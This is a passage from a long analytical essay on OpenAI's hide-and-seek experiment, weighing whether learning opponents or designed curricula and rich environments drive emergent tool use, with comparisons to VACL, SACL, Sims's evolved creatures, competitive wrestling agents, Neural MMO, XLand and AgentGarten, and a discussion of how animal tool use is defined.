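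A different kind of curiosity reward might have worked better. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. They measured the variety of situations each player had encountered (entropy) and how much control the player had over what happened next (empowerment). Both correlated with human players' progress, but variety rose quickly and then leveled off, while control kept rising. Since counting visits rewards variety, OpenAI's agents may have been following a signal that is useful mainly at the start. A reward for control might have led them to the ramps, which let an agent reach places it otherwise couldn't, but the evidence for this is a correlation from another game.

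A harsher environment is another possible remedy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews the ways intrinsic rewards fail to produce sustained exploration or increasingly complex behavior. It proposes an experiment in a world where limited resources would stop agents from keeping up an otherwise stable routine. Scarcity would make old behavior fail, much as a better opponent does in hide-and-seek.

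### What else changed along with the opponents

OpenAI's comparison shows that two standard novelty rewards gave agents little reason to handle boxes when the agents had the same information as in hide-and-seek. It doesn't show how much the opponents contributed, because several other conditions changed too.

| | Hide-and-seek | Novelty-seeking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Depends on who can see whom | Depends on how unfamiliar the situation is |
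| Opponents | Learning | None |
| Starting positions | Anywhere in the arena | Within a quarter of the arena |
| Ramps | Two | None in most of the training |
| Number of agents | Two to six | One, or one to three with the full description |

The researchers had practical reasons for these differences. They confined the starting positions to a quarter of the arena so that the agents could still earn rewards by exploring the rest. They removed the ramps because they planned to test the agents' skills on five other tasks, only one of which included ramps. But an agent that trains without ramps can't learn to climb them, however much it is rewarded for exploring.

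The researchers compared the novelty-seeking agents by how far agents and boxes moved. This is a poor measure of tool use, because an agent that pushes a box around the arena for the whole game without building anything scores far higher than a hider that makes a shelter by pulling the box half a meter into a doorway and locking it.

A reward based on being seen requires seekers, but they don't have to learn. Baker and colleagues could have avoided changing the reward by using seekers that followed a fixed script, or frozen copies of seekers from earlier in training. They report no run of either kind. Against a scripted seeker that only chases, hiders would still have a reason to build forts but no reason to lock the ramps. It is harder to guess what new hiders would learn against frozen seekers that could already climb or surf.

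### Ramp use against a hider that never moves

In 2021, a group that included Yi Wu, a member of OpenAI's hide-and-seek team, ran a test of this kind for one strategy. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* describes a seeker, a hider and a ramp in the quadrant world, a small arena with a single room in one corner. The hider stays in the room, which has no open door, so the seeker can reach it only by climbing over the wall. The seeker receives +1 at each step if it has found the hider and −1 otherwise. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the seeker can observe the whole arena.

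Because the hider does nothing, an inanimate object could take its place. The seeker's task is more like a capuchin cracking a nut than a contest with an opponent.

The researchers compared five ways of choosing the starting positions. Each seeker trained for 25 million steps, or about 417,000 games of 60 steps. The success rate is how often the seeker had found the hider in the last five steps of a game, averaged over three training runs.

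| Method | How it chooses what the seeker practices | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | At random from all possible starts | 15.3% ± 16.1 |
| GoalGAN | A neural network generates tasks of suitable difficulty | 6.4% ± 7.5 |
| AMIGo | A second learner, the teacher, sets increasingly hard goals | 40.8% ± 29.2 |
| Reverse curriculum generation | Begins close to the goal and works outward | 76.7% ± 2.1 |
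| VACL, the researchers' own method | Begins with easy starts and spreads out from those the seeker has mastered | 99.7% ± 0.5 |

The hider was equally passive in all five cases, so the differences come from how the seeker practiced. The seeker rarely learned to use the ramp in the time available with random starts, but almost always did with VACL. The large spreads for random starts and AMIGo suggest that the seeker learned much more in some runs than in others.

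VACL's easiest starts have the ramp right against the wall and the seeker next to the ramp. From there, a seeker acting almost at random has a reasonable chance of going up and over. Once the seeker succeeds reliably from one start, the program makes new ones nearby:

$$\phi_{\text{new}}=\phi_{\text{solved}}+\epsilon f(\phi_{\text{solved}})+\text{noise}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of the positions of the agents and objects, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The function $f$ points away from other starts that the seeker has already mastered, so the program doesn't keep producing near-copies of them. In the ramp game, the researchers divided the floor into a 30-by-30 grid and set both the step size and the noise to one square. The program discards impossible arrangements, such as a ramp inside a wall. About 95% of the practice games use starts that the seeker hasn't yet mastered, and the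 rest use ones it has. Over time, the practice spreads to starts in which the ramp is farther from the wall and the seeker is farther from the ramp.

The table may overstate VACL's advantage over GoalGAN and AMIGo, because those two methods apparently had to find manageable tasks without a hint about what an easy one looks like. VACL still did better in two simpler games without ramps, where the researchers gave the other two methods that hint.

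The same program also trained agents to lock boxes with no opponent. Two agents had to lock two boxes and return to where they had started, and they received no reward until both boxes were locked. After 180 million steps, VACL's agents succeeded 97.3% of the time, while no other method averaged more than 5%.

Agents can therefore learn both climbing and locking without a learning opponent, if somebody rewards the result and arranges the practice. Baker and colleagues cite earlier projects in which robots and simulated agents learned to use tools without opponents, and point out that their designers had explicitly rewarded tool use.

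In VACL, the hider doesn't learn, but the method chooses starting states based on what the seeker can do so far. With random starting states, the success rate was only 15.3%. So a learner in this game seems to need something that adjusts the difficulty, but it doesn't have to be a learning opponent.

VACL also requires the task to stay the same, because it treats a start as mastered for good. This is safe with a motionless hider, but one that learned could begin pulling the ramp into the room, and the seeker would then fail from many of the starts it had mastered. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption holds only when agents cooperate fully, and they left competitive games for future work.

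### Choosing an opponent and choosing a start

Several of the same researchers turned to competitive games in 2023. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* distinguishes between choosing an agent's opponent and choosing where a game starts. Self-play takes care of the opponent, who improves along with the agent. But each game still starts from the beginning, so an agent may almost never reach the situations it most needs to practice.

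In their $n$-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the number of samples needed grows like $3^n$ if training always starts at round one, but only like $n$ if it can start at later rounds. The program can find those later rounds during training by saving each new round that a game reaches and starting other games there. Since the first player wins a third of the rounds in random play, each further round takes three tries to reach on average. The learner then works backward from the last round and needs fewer than 65 samples for each additional round. For ten rounds, that comes to about 640 samples, compared with an average of 59,049 games to see one reward when starting from round one.

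Self-play showed the same weakness in a game with movement, a simulated chase in which three slow predators pursued one faster prey around a square arena with two obstacles. When everyone started in random places, ordinary self-play produced strategies about as good as those from the researchers' program, SACL. When the predators started in one corner and the prey in the opposite one, self-play had not found the best strategies after 40 million steps. The researchers attribute this to the starting distance between predators and prey. The agents had learning opponents in both versions, but too little useful contact with them in the harder one.

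SACL combines the two kinds of curriculum. The hiders and the seeker keep learning from each other, while 70% of the games start from saved situations. In hide-and-seek, this combination halved the experience needed for the four phases of the quadrant world.

SACL shows that a good choice of starts makes competition more efficient. It doesn't show that starts can replace competition, because the program relies on the opponents to tell it where to start. In this game, it gives each saved situation $s$ the weight

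$$w(s)=\left(\bar V_{\text{new}}(s)-\bar V_{\text{old}}(s)\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}[V(s)]$$

and picks situations with a high weight more often. $\bar V$ is the average of the two sides' predictions of the score, counted from one side's point of view, before and after the latest round of training. The variance is large when the predictions disagree. If an average prediction moves from 10 to 14 and the predictions agree, the weight is 16. If nothing has changed and they agree, it is 0.

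In hide-and-seek, many of these changes come from the other side's discoveries. The hiders' average score was about −20 once the seeker could chase. It rose to about 30 when the hiders blocked the door, fell to 25 when the seeker used the ramp, and rose to 40 when the hiders defended against the ramp. Each shift changes the predicted value of many situations and so redirects the practice. If the hiders stopped learning, the predictions would eventually stop changing, and the program would have little left to guide it.

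The best start can also depend on the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a program that chooses the opponent and the environment as a pair, favoring pairs with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best score it could have achieved. In one comparison of 16 random environments and a collection of opponents, the opponent and the environment that each had the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret, so a program that chose them separately would have missed that pair.

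### Rewarding each step toward a shelter

Kamal and colleagues combined learning opponents with a more heavily designed curriculum. Their hiders played four levels with more and more doors and windows to block, moving up a level once their reward was high enough. Each opening had one matching object that could close it. Hiders earned a small reward for every moment out of sight and another for each opening they closed. A new game began as soon as an agent achieved the next strategy.

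The researchers omitted ramps because their agents could fly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a designed curriculum could produce the four later phases. The seekers learned to fly in through open windows, and the hiders did not progress beyond running away and blocking the openings.

Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, which they claim is 22.7 million fewer than OpenAI's hiders needed. But OpenAI's figure of 25 million counts games, not steps, and at 240 steps per game it comes to 6 billion steps. The difference is therefore much larger than they claimed, though the comparison is uneven because their hiders were rewarded for blocking a doorway, which OpenAI's hiders had to discover was useful.

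The test of the staged levels is also hard to interpret. Over 3.3 million steps, hiders trained with the staged levels hid better and earned more reward than hiders trained without them, which only learned to run away. But in the main training run, the hiders stayed on the first and easiest level until 5.7 million steps. If the test followed the same schedule, the staged group never left that level, and its higher reward may only reflect an easier task.

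A lone agent can also learn tool use from a series of designed rewards. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) compares single agents with groups in a crafting game that scores achievements such as collecting coal or placing a furnace. Overall scores were similar, but agents in groups more often reached the harder achievements, which the researchers attribute to shared tools. For example, an agent that lacked the materials for a crafting table could use one that another agent had left behind. The other agents helped by changing the physical world, without competing or deliberately cooperating.

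### Freezing one of two learners

*Search Self-play* (2025) used language models to run the comparison missing from hide-and-seek, in which one side stops learning. One model sets tasks that require searching for information, and another tries to solve them. When the researchers froze the task-setter, the solver's reward soon leveled off near 0.9 because it had mastered that fixed range of tasks. Training both models produced a higher average score than training either one alone.

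The researchers call joint training "decisively superior" to training against a fixed opponent. Their result is good evidence that agents eventually stop learning anything new from a fixed opponent. It doesn't show that they would also stop learning from a designed curriculum, because nobody replaced the fixed tasks with harder ones as the agents improved.

A learner could also adapt too closely to an opponent that never changes, which is called overfitting. If a frozen hider always built its fort in the same corner, a new seeker could learn one route to that corner and fail against forts built anywhere else.

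But search tasks have no ramps or boxes, so *Search Self-play* can't show whether a learner facing a frozen opponent would discover a new physical tool.

### Did the designers reuse a problem that opponents had discovered?

One reading of the VACL result is that the seekers in hide-and-seek needed practice problems that gradually became harder, but these didn't have to come from an opponent. In 2019 the hiders provided them by building better and better forts, and in 2021 a program provided them by moving the ramp and the seeker a little at a time.

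On the other reading, the designers could write that curriculum only because they already knew what behavior it should teach. OpenAI's agents had shown that a seeker can use a ramp to get into a closed shelter. The later researchers supplied the closed room and the ramp, and chose easy starts in which most of the solution was already in place. When SACL's designers repeated the ramp task against a hider with a fixed policy, they used the same easy starts and got similar results.

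The second reading isn't very convincing for ramp use. OpenAI's researchers put the ramps in the arena and were not surprised when the seekers used them. Anyone who knows what a ramp is for could have designed the same exercise before 2019. The pretrained agents in *AgentGarten* also started with this kind of knowledge, although they still had an opponent to use it against.

Box surfing is a much better case for a learning opponent. Nobody on the team knew that an agent could ride a box, so nobody could have designed a series of lessons to teach it. A designer could do so now by starting the seeker on a box next to the fort, then moving the starting point back toward the ramp over later lessons. Seekers would probably learn to surf much faster this way than in the original game, but the designer would be teaching them a trick that earlier agents had discovered through competition.

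The disagreement is partly about which of a learning opponent's contributions must be replaced when there isn't one. Learning hiders create a problem for the seekers when they shut themselves in or lock the ramps far away. They also create easier versions of that problem earlier in training, when their forts have gaps and they leave things unlocked. VACL supplied the easier versions without a learning opponent, but its designerswrote the original problem themselves.

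An experiment could separate these contributions by giving the seeker the problem without any hint of the solution. The designers would put a motionless hider in a fort, lock the ramps at the edge of the arena and leave a few boxes loose. Suppose surfing takes four steps in a row, and an untrained seeker has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right. From an ordinary start, it would succeed about once in 100 million games. If the program saved each unfamiliar situation, such as a seeker standing on a box, and started new games from there, the seeker would need about 100 tries per step, or 400 in all. The real chances are unknown, and the program would have to recognize which situations were worth saving before any of them had led to a reward. VACL can't do this because it works outward from starts where the seeker already succeeds. A reward for novelty might help if the description of the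 situation included the right details.

If the seeker learned to surf under these conditions, agents would not need learning opponents to discover even the strangest of the six strategies. But someone would still have had to think of locking the ramps, which the hiders discovered in the original game.

Researchers could use frozen opponents to test whether the problems have to come from a rival that is still learning. They could save copies of the hiders from each phase of a completed run, then train new seekers against these copies in the original order. The copies would present the same series of problems but would not adapt to the new seekers. If the new seekers learned to climb and surf about as quickly as the originals, the order of the problems would matter more than the live competition. The saved hiders would still have learned their skills by competing, so a stricter test would use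 hiders scripted by someone who had never seen the results.

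## Do other simulated contests show the same growth?

Researchers have made simulated agents compete since at least 1994, in settings from a bare wrestling ring to a vast collection of landscapes. Nobody designed these contests to separate the effect of the rivals from the effect of the physical world. But the rivals and physical worlds differ widely between contests, so they can help show whether hide-and-seek is typical. A contest shows the same growth if new strategies keep appearing in response to earlier ones and some of them use objects as tools.

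### A fight over a cube

The oldest case is Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, in which virtual animals made of jointed blocks competed for a green cube. Their bodies evolved together with the artificial neurons that moved them, so a creature's descendants could do better by growing a longer arm or by using the same arm differently.

Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube, and the simulation ran for eight seconds. The program then measured each creature's distance from the cube, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and gave the first creature a score of

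$$f_1 = 1+\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_1+d_2}$$

If one creature finished 1 meter from the cube and the other 3 meters away, the nearer one scored 1.5 and the other 0.5. A creature could therefore raise its score by getting closer to the cube or by keeping its rival away.

A typical population had 300 creatures. A fifth of them survived each generation, and their mutated offspring replaced the rest. Most runs had two species, and each creature competed against the other species' best creature from the previous generation. That comes to about 30,000 contests in 100 generations, far fewer than the 25 million games that OpenAI's agents played before they built forts. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Any progress toward the cube raised a creature's score, whereas hiders got no points for a fort that still had a gap a seeker could see through.

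Some of the runs resemble Humphrey's ratchet. Once both species could reach the cube, they evolved counter-strategies. Some creatures pushed the rival aside, some knocked the cube away and followed it, and others covered it up. A small change in the other species was enough to defeat some of these counter-strategies. Others permanently defeated the old strategy, so the losing species had to evolve a new one to regain the lead. But in some runs one species stayed ahead throughout, and in one the weaker species never evolved an effective challenge.

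The two scores always averaged 1, so they couldn't show whether both species were improving. Sims judged the runs by watching them, and later matched the best creatures from many runs against each other. The overall winner swept the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. Although the species adapted to each other over generations, most creatures made much the same movements whatever their rival did. Only a few used their light sensors to follow the cube when it moved.

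Other creatures in the collection evolved without rivals, so they provide a rough comparison. Sims selected them for swimming, walking, jumping or following, and they developed their own ways of moving. A rival therefore wasn't necessary for a body and its controls to evolve together. Rivals added behavior such as pinning and blocking, which only makes sense against an opponent.

Sims also dealt with quirks like the one that later made box surfing possible. The published outtakes show creatures finding unexpected ways to cheat, and Sims warned that evolution would inevitably exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation. Even with perfect physics, a tall creature could win by falling onto the cube, so Sims made taller creatures start farther back. As in hide-and-seek, the strategies depended partly on which shortcuts the designer blocked.

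### Wrestling in a nearly empty arena

Sims's creatures fought over an object, but the agents in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) had little more than a floor and an opponent. Each agent was either a four-legged "ant" with eight motorized joints or a humanoid with 17. They trained with PPO, as the hide-and-seek agents later did. A win usually added 1,000 points and a loss subtracted 1,000.

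| Contest | How to win | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side first | Ants blocked and toppled each other; humanoids ran fast and tried to avoid collisions |
| You Shall Not Pass | One agent has to get across, and the other has to stop it and stay standing | The blocker raised its hand, and the runner learned to duck |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Humanoids took a stable stance and butted with their heads; one stepped aside at the edge when its opponent charged |
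| Kick and Defend | Score a penalty or save it | The kicker feinted left and right; the defender used its hands and legs |

Many of these skills, such as ducking and feinting, were not rewarded directly, although a successful defender earned extra points for touching the ball and for staying on its feet. Ducking under a raised hand is also a clear example of one strategy countering another, but this sequence of strategies is much shorter than the six phases of hide-and-seek.

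Bansal and colleagues concluded that competition can produce behavior "far more complex than the environment itself." They argue that opponents provide the complexity the environment lacks. Even in an empty ring, a wrestler's task gets harder as the other wrestler improves. They give Go as another example.

### How simple is a ring with a humanoid in it?

The ring may be simple, but the humanoid has 17 motorized joints. If each could take only three positions, the body would have 3¹⁷ postures, or about 129 million. The ant, with eight joints, would have 6,561. OpenAI's hiders are spheres with no limbs. The wrestlers' bodies are part of the physical world too, since gravity and friction determine whether a shove topples the opponent or the agent that shoves. The wrestling contests therefore had a complex physical world, and most of that complexity was in the players.

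Bansal and colleagues trained some wrestlers in a pool of three policies, so that each met more varied opponents. The humanoids became much better than humanoids trained by ordinary self-play, but the ants gained little. The researchers suspect that ants from different runs behaved too much alike for the variety to help. Both bodies had the same contest and training method, so the body seems to have limited how many styles of wrestling there were to learn.

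Competition also failed to get the agents started. An untrained humanoid falls over, so it almost never wins by chance, and training has nothing to reinforce. The researchers therefore added a reward for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and phased it out:

$$r_t=\alpha_t s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,R_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the reward for basic skills at step $t$, and $R_t$ is the result of the contest, which is zero until the last step. The weight $\alpha_t$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10% to 15% of training. When $\alpha_t$ is one half, a win is worth 500 points instead of 1,000, and good walking earns half its original reward.

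The agents needed this reward early in training, but it had to be removed later. When the researchers kept it throughout, sumo wrestlers learned to stand in the middle of the ring, and kickers carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. These agents lost to agents that were eventually rewarded only for the result of the contest. The agents therefore learned to walk through a reward the researchers designed, and then learned to wrestle by competing. The hide-and-seek agents didn't have to learn to walk first because they were spheres that moved by applying a force to themselves and couldn't fall over.

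The choice of training opponent mattered too. Humanoids that trained only against the latest version of their sumo opponent won 25% of their matches against humanoids from the other training schemes. Those that trained against versions from the second half of the opponent's history won 63%. The first group may have lost the ability to beat older styles.

A further experiment tested how long a sumo wrestler and an agent that had learned to walk alone could stay upright in a simulated wind. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted an average of 372 steps and the walker 179. In the strongest, the figures were 123 and 95. But only the wrestler had practiced against something that pushed it. A lone agent trained against random shoves would be a fairer comparison, and it might do just as well as the wrestler.

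### Crowds that compete for food

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from Bansal and colleagues. In their view, competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself." It makes more of what an environment offers, but it can't produce diverse behavior in an environment that doesn't support it. They point out that jungles have more biodiversity than deserts, and deserts more than the highest mountain peaks. (The two papers don't come from rival camps. Igor Mordatch of the hide-and-seek team co-wrote both.)

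Their simulation is a grid world modeled on online role-playing games with many players. Up to 128 agents live on one map and earn a point for every time step they survive. Each starts with 32 units of food and 32 of water and uses one of each per step. An agent that finds neither starts to lose health after 32 steps and dies about five steps later. Agents can also attack others and take some of their food and water. The strongest attack kills a fully healthy agent in one hit but works only at close range.

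A lone agent has to learn very little because it can live on about eight forest tiles near water. Each tile yields five units of food, enough for five steps, and takes an average of 40 steps to grow back. At that rate, 128 agents need about a thousand tiles. Agents in a crowd have to travel because their neighbors have already emptied the nearest tiles.

On a fixed map, the agents covered more ground as their numbers grew. Suarez and colleagues say that the agents learned to explore only because of the other agents. If so, competition created a reason to explore rather than enlarging an existing one, and "magnifier" is too weak a word. But total coverage would probably rise somewhat with more agents even if none of them changed its habits, because 128 agents are in more places than eight. Putting agents from a crowded world on an empty map would show whether they had learned to explore.

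The pattern was much weaker when the map changed from world to world, and populations of 8, 32 and 128 all explored well. An agent that can't rely on finding food in the same place needs to search even if it has few rivals. This resembles the result from hide-and-seek without walls, where variety in the arena and variety in the teams partly substituted for each other.

Competitors still mattered when the maps varied. In another experiment with varied maps, the researchers trained populations of up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then merged them in pairs. The agents from the larger population always survived longer. The larger populations also contained more separately trained networks, one for every 16 agents, so their advantage may have come from the variety of their neighbors as well as the number.

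Agents in Neural MMO learned to keep their distance and attack when they had an opening, but they did not develop a long series of strategies and counter-strategies. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural MMO v1.3* that eight populations divided the map into distinct territories, but adding more eventually made no difference, as 32 had already exhausted the available ways of exploring it. The map had a limited number of places to specialize in and no objects that agents could pick up or build with.

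### Can both claims be right?

The two claims conflict less once "environment" is clearly defined. It can mean the rules and scenery, which take little space to describe in sumo or Go, or everything the players can do there, which is enormous in both. Bansal and colleagues are right that an environment with a short description can produce complex behavior when there is a good opponent. Suarez and colleagues are right that the opponent also needs a range of possible actions, which the players' bodies provided in sumo.

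Researchers could test this directly by putting two limbless spheres in the sumo ring and letting them learn for as long as the humanoids did. The spheres would probably learn to charge and sidestep, and perhaps to feint, but they couldn't learn to take a stance or trip an opponent. If they still developed as many strategies and counter-strategies as the humanoids, the bodies would matter less than they seem to.

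### Many worlds and many games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind system with both rich worlds and other players. It generates three-dimensional landscapes with movable objects, then generates games to play in them. Games have up to three players, who can carry objects. Each player also has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or a player for three seconds.

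A game is a set of goals built from simple relations such as being near, seeing or holding something. One player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and another might have to prevent that. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's only goal is to see the hider, and the hider's only goal is to avoid being seen. The games range from full cooperation to direct conflict.

Most random combinations are too easy or too hard to be useful for training, so a program tested each proposed task before using it. It kept a task if a player acting at random did badly and the agent reliably did better than that player but rarely got a high score. As the agents improved, different tasks passed the test.

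The agents trained in five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the one before. In the first two generations, the researchers also used a method they call self reward-play, which rewards an agent for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. For example, an agent whose goal was to hold a sphere would earn a reward for picking it up and another for putting it down. This gave the agents a reason to keep changing the world and in effect made each agent its own opponent.

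The other players in XLand didn't learn during a game or between games. At first they did nothing or acted at random. After each generation, the best agent joined them as a fixed opponent or partner. This setup is therefore close to the proposed hide-and-seek experiment in which new seekers would face saved hiders from earlier in training. The agents kept improving. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, including every one that people could solve. It could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never trained on, and the researchers observed simple tool use.

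From the third generation on, the program selected stronger opponents and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed it to. It selected only tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and these increasingly involved capable opponents. This supports the idea that good opponents are useful because they provide problems of the right difficulty.

XLand also shows that good opponents and varied worlds are not enough. When researchers trained new agents with a varied set of other players, those trained with the full method earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Without task selection and self reward-play, agents learned nothing useful, even though they still had the other players and all the worlds. The way an agent practices can therefore matter as much as what it practices on. But nobody tested agents without the other players, or in a single world, so we can't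 tell from XLand how much either contributed.

### Tools and food that others leave behind

Rivals can also help each other learn without meaning to. In the crafting game of *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, a 2025 study, groups of four agents reached the harder achievements more often than lone agents did. The researchers logged who placed and who used each crafting table, and found that agents used their own in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked among four agents' tables at random. An agent gets no further reward for placing a second table, so it has good reason to use an existing one.

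The agents don't seem to have learned by watching each other. When the researchers let a new agent see an already trained expert, it completed an average of 14.4 of the 22 achievements, compared with 15.4 when the expert was invisible. The invisible expert's tools remained in the world, so the comparison separates the benefit of watching an expert from the benefit of using what it makes. But the test is weak, because the expert averaged only 15.8 achievements, so watching it could have helped little.

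Agents completed fewer achievements when the researchers gave them a point for each attack on another agent and took half a point from the victim. The researchers present this as evidence against the suggestion in *Neural MMO* that competition leads to more complex behavior, but the scoring is a simpler explanation. An achievement earns a point only once per game, while an attack earns one every time, so agents had a reason to fight instead of making things. Each attack also took a fixed amount of health from the victim, so a better weapon apparently gave no advantage against a rival. Competition therefore gave agents little reason to use tools, whereas in hide-and-seek a team that handles boxes and ramps well is more likely to win.

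In evolutionary simulations by Bejjani and colleagues, also from 2025, even dead competitors changed what the survivors could do. Agents that wandered inland and couldn't find their way back died of thirst, leaving their biomass on the land. In one run, this nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land within 50,000 steps, while the population in the water shrank for lack of food. Any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water had a large food supply to itself. On the three largest beach maps, agents evolved to do this in all 12 runs with a compass, but in only one of 12 without one.

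The shape of the land also mattered. On maps of the same size and under the same rules of competition, agents with a compass evolved these trips in all four runs on an island, all four on an isthmus, three of four beside a channel, and two of four around a lake. The researchers suspect that the island and the isthmus are easier because there, unlike on the other maps, walking straight east or west always leads back to water.

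### Why is the series longer in hide-and-seek?

None of these simulations reports a series of strategies as long and well documented as the six phases.

| Simulation | What the world offers | What the other agents do | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims | One movable cube and bodies that evolve | Fight over the cube and evolve | Grabbing, blocking and counter-moves, in some runs |
| Bansal and colleagues | A flat arena and bodies with many joints | Fight, race or play for a goal, and learn | Wrestling, ducking and feinting |
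| Suarez and colleagues | Food, water and terrain on a grid | Use up food, attack and learn | Exploration and separate territories |
| Stooke and colleagues | Many landscapes and movable objects | Help or compete, but don't learn | Broad competence and simple tool use |
| *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* | Materials and tools | Leave tools behind and learn | Harder achievements, no gain from adding attacks |
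| Bejjani and colleagues | Land, water and three resources | Eat, attack, die and evolve | Long foraging trips and predation |
| Hide-and-seek | Boxes, ramps, walls and locks | Hide or seek, and learn | Six phases, most of them with tools |

Locks may be part of the reason. Seekers can't unlock a box that a hider has locked, so they have to find a different kind of action. In the other contests, doing the same thing better is often enough. A sumo wrestler can answer a strong push with a stronger one, and a creature that loses the cube can grab it back. In *Neural MMO*, an empty forest tile soon grows food again.

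But part of the difference may lie in what researchers recorded. Locked ramps are easier to count than wrestling stances, and Baker and colleagues counted them over hundreds of millions of games. Bansal and colleagues describe the skills their agents learned, partly from different training runs, but don't say when each skill appeared or which one it replaced, so a longer series of skills could have gone unnoticed. Researchers could look for one by saving copies of the wrestlers throughout training and checking how each version beats earlier ones.

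### Hide-and-seek with players that know about ramps

The closest comparison is *AgentGarten*, from October 2026, which replays hide-and-seek with a pretrained model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, playing both sides. The players take turns, so the hider arranges the scene first and can't react once the search begins.

A simulator tracks the objects, and a video model turns their shapes into the realistic first-person images that the players see. The hider and the seeker keep separate notes, which start empty and can include code for later players to reuse. The players store their experience in these notes, whereas OpenAI's 2019 agents stored theirs in the weights of a neural network.

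The paper reports shelters by round 4 and ramp use by round 10, but each round is five games, so its phrase "a handful of games" understates how long these took. The figures also come from a single recorded run, and another might be faster or slower.

One seeker's first leap from a ramp fell short. It moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. This shows what the players still had to learn, such as where to put a ramp and how to control their movements from images alone.

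It isn't clear that the hider's progress drove the seeker to use the ramp. The paper's table of milestones refers to ramps for entering shelters, but in the games it describes, a seeker carries a ramp to an inner wall and climbs over. If that wall was part of the arena, it would have been in the way whether or not the hider had learned to build. The paper also doesn't report that hiders later guarded the ramps, which was the next phase in OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

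The same method worked without an opponent. *AgentGarten* includes four other worlds, each with four rounds of practice:

- Two drivers who had to cross a one-lane bridge in opposite directions cut their time from 71 to 41 seconds.
- Two herding dogs left one of four sheep outside the pen in the first round and penned all four in every later round.
- A player who tried to keep a dog happy raised its score from 13 to 19.
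- A player that moved rocks with a wheel loader went from 30 points to 90.9, although it scored zero in the second round.

The samples are small, with one game per round, so some of the improvement could be luck. Still, the results suggest that a pretrained player can improve through practice and notes without a rival. A seeker might have learned to climb just as quickly in 50 games against a fixed wall with a motionless hider behind it, but the study didn't test this.

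The model learned about ramps from people, who use them for many purposes unrelated to opponents. The experiment can therefore show when an agent with this prior knowledge chooses to use a ramp and how soon it succeeds, but not what produced the idea. The model's training data may even include accounts of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, since the 2019 results were widely available online.

A better test for pretrained agents would use a trick that couldn't have been in their training data. Researchers could build a simulator with a new physical quirk, as useful and unexpected as box surfing was in 2019. Some seekers would play against hiders that kept learning, and others would practice alone on a fixed fort that they could enter only by using the quirk. If both groups discovered the quirk equally often, the learning opponents would have added little beyond what the fort provided.

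## Did the agents learn general skills, or learn to plan?

The six phases record what the agents did, and agents can learn to do more things without becoming more capable in general. A chess player who memorizes ten more openings may be no better in an unfamiliar position and may not look any further ahead. More complex behavior in hide-and-seek could mean that the agents gained more strategies, skills they could use outside the game, or a network that searches through possible actions before picking one. The phases establish only that the agents gained strategies. Baker and colleagues also tested for general skills, with mixed results, but they don't report looking for planning inside the network.

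### Which strategies count as tool use?

Shumaker, Walkup and Beck gave the standard modern definition of tool use in *Animal Tool Behavior* (2011), which Dani and Ramsey discuss at length in *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (2025). Tool use is using an external object to more efficiently change the form, position or condition of another object, another animal or the user's own body. The user must hold the tool during or before use and be responsible for orienting it properly.

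A ramp that a seeker drags to a wall fits this definition well. The seeker holds and aims the ramp before using it to change its own position. A surfed box fits too, because the seeker grabs it and steers it. The locked ramp that the seeker climbs to get onto the box is more doubtful, since the hiders put it there. The seeker is more like a rock climber using the bumps on a boulder, which Dani and Ramsey don't count as tool use.

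Forts are harder to classify. Shumaker and colleagues have a separate category, construction, for useful, semipermanent structures, such as nests, that an animal makes by linking objects together and doesn't hold as a whole once they are finished. A fort of three boxes is closer to a nest than to a hammer, although the locks fix the boxes in place and not to one another. A single box in a doorway has only one part, so it might be a tool instead, if blocking a seeker's view counts as changing the seeker's "condition." Shumaker and colleagues accepted that a tool can work by changing what another animal perceives, but they left this out of their definition.

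On this reading, ramp defense and surf defense don't count as tool use. A hider that locks a ramp at the edge of the arena handles the ramp but doesn't use it on anything; it only keeps the seekers from using it. Ramp use and box surfing are therefore the two clear cases, and fort building is borderline.

How much this distinction matters is debatable. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, Hansell and Ruxton consider it arbitrary to separate tool use from construction. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* notes that many birds build nests with sticks but very few go on to use tools, which counts against treating the two as one ability. Tool use needs some boundary in any case. The survey *Robot tool use* points out that if any use of an object toward a goal counted, a robot would be using a tool whenever it stood on the floor.

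Fitting the definition is also weak evidence of intelligence. Dani and Ramsey describe a 2011 experiment by Teschke and colleagues with woodpecker finches, a species in which some birds use tools and others don't. The researchers expected the tool users to learn to solve new physical problems faster, because the problems resembled their natural tool use. The tool users did no better on those problems, and outperformed the other birds on only one general learning task.

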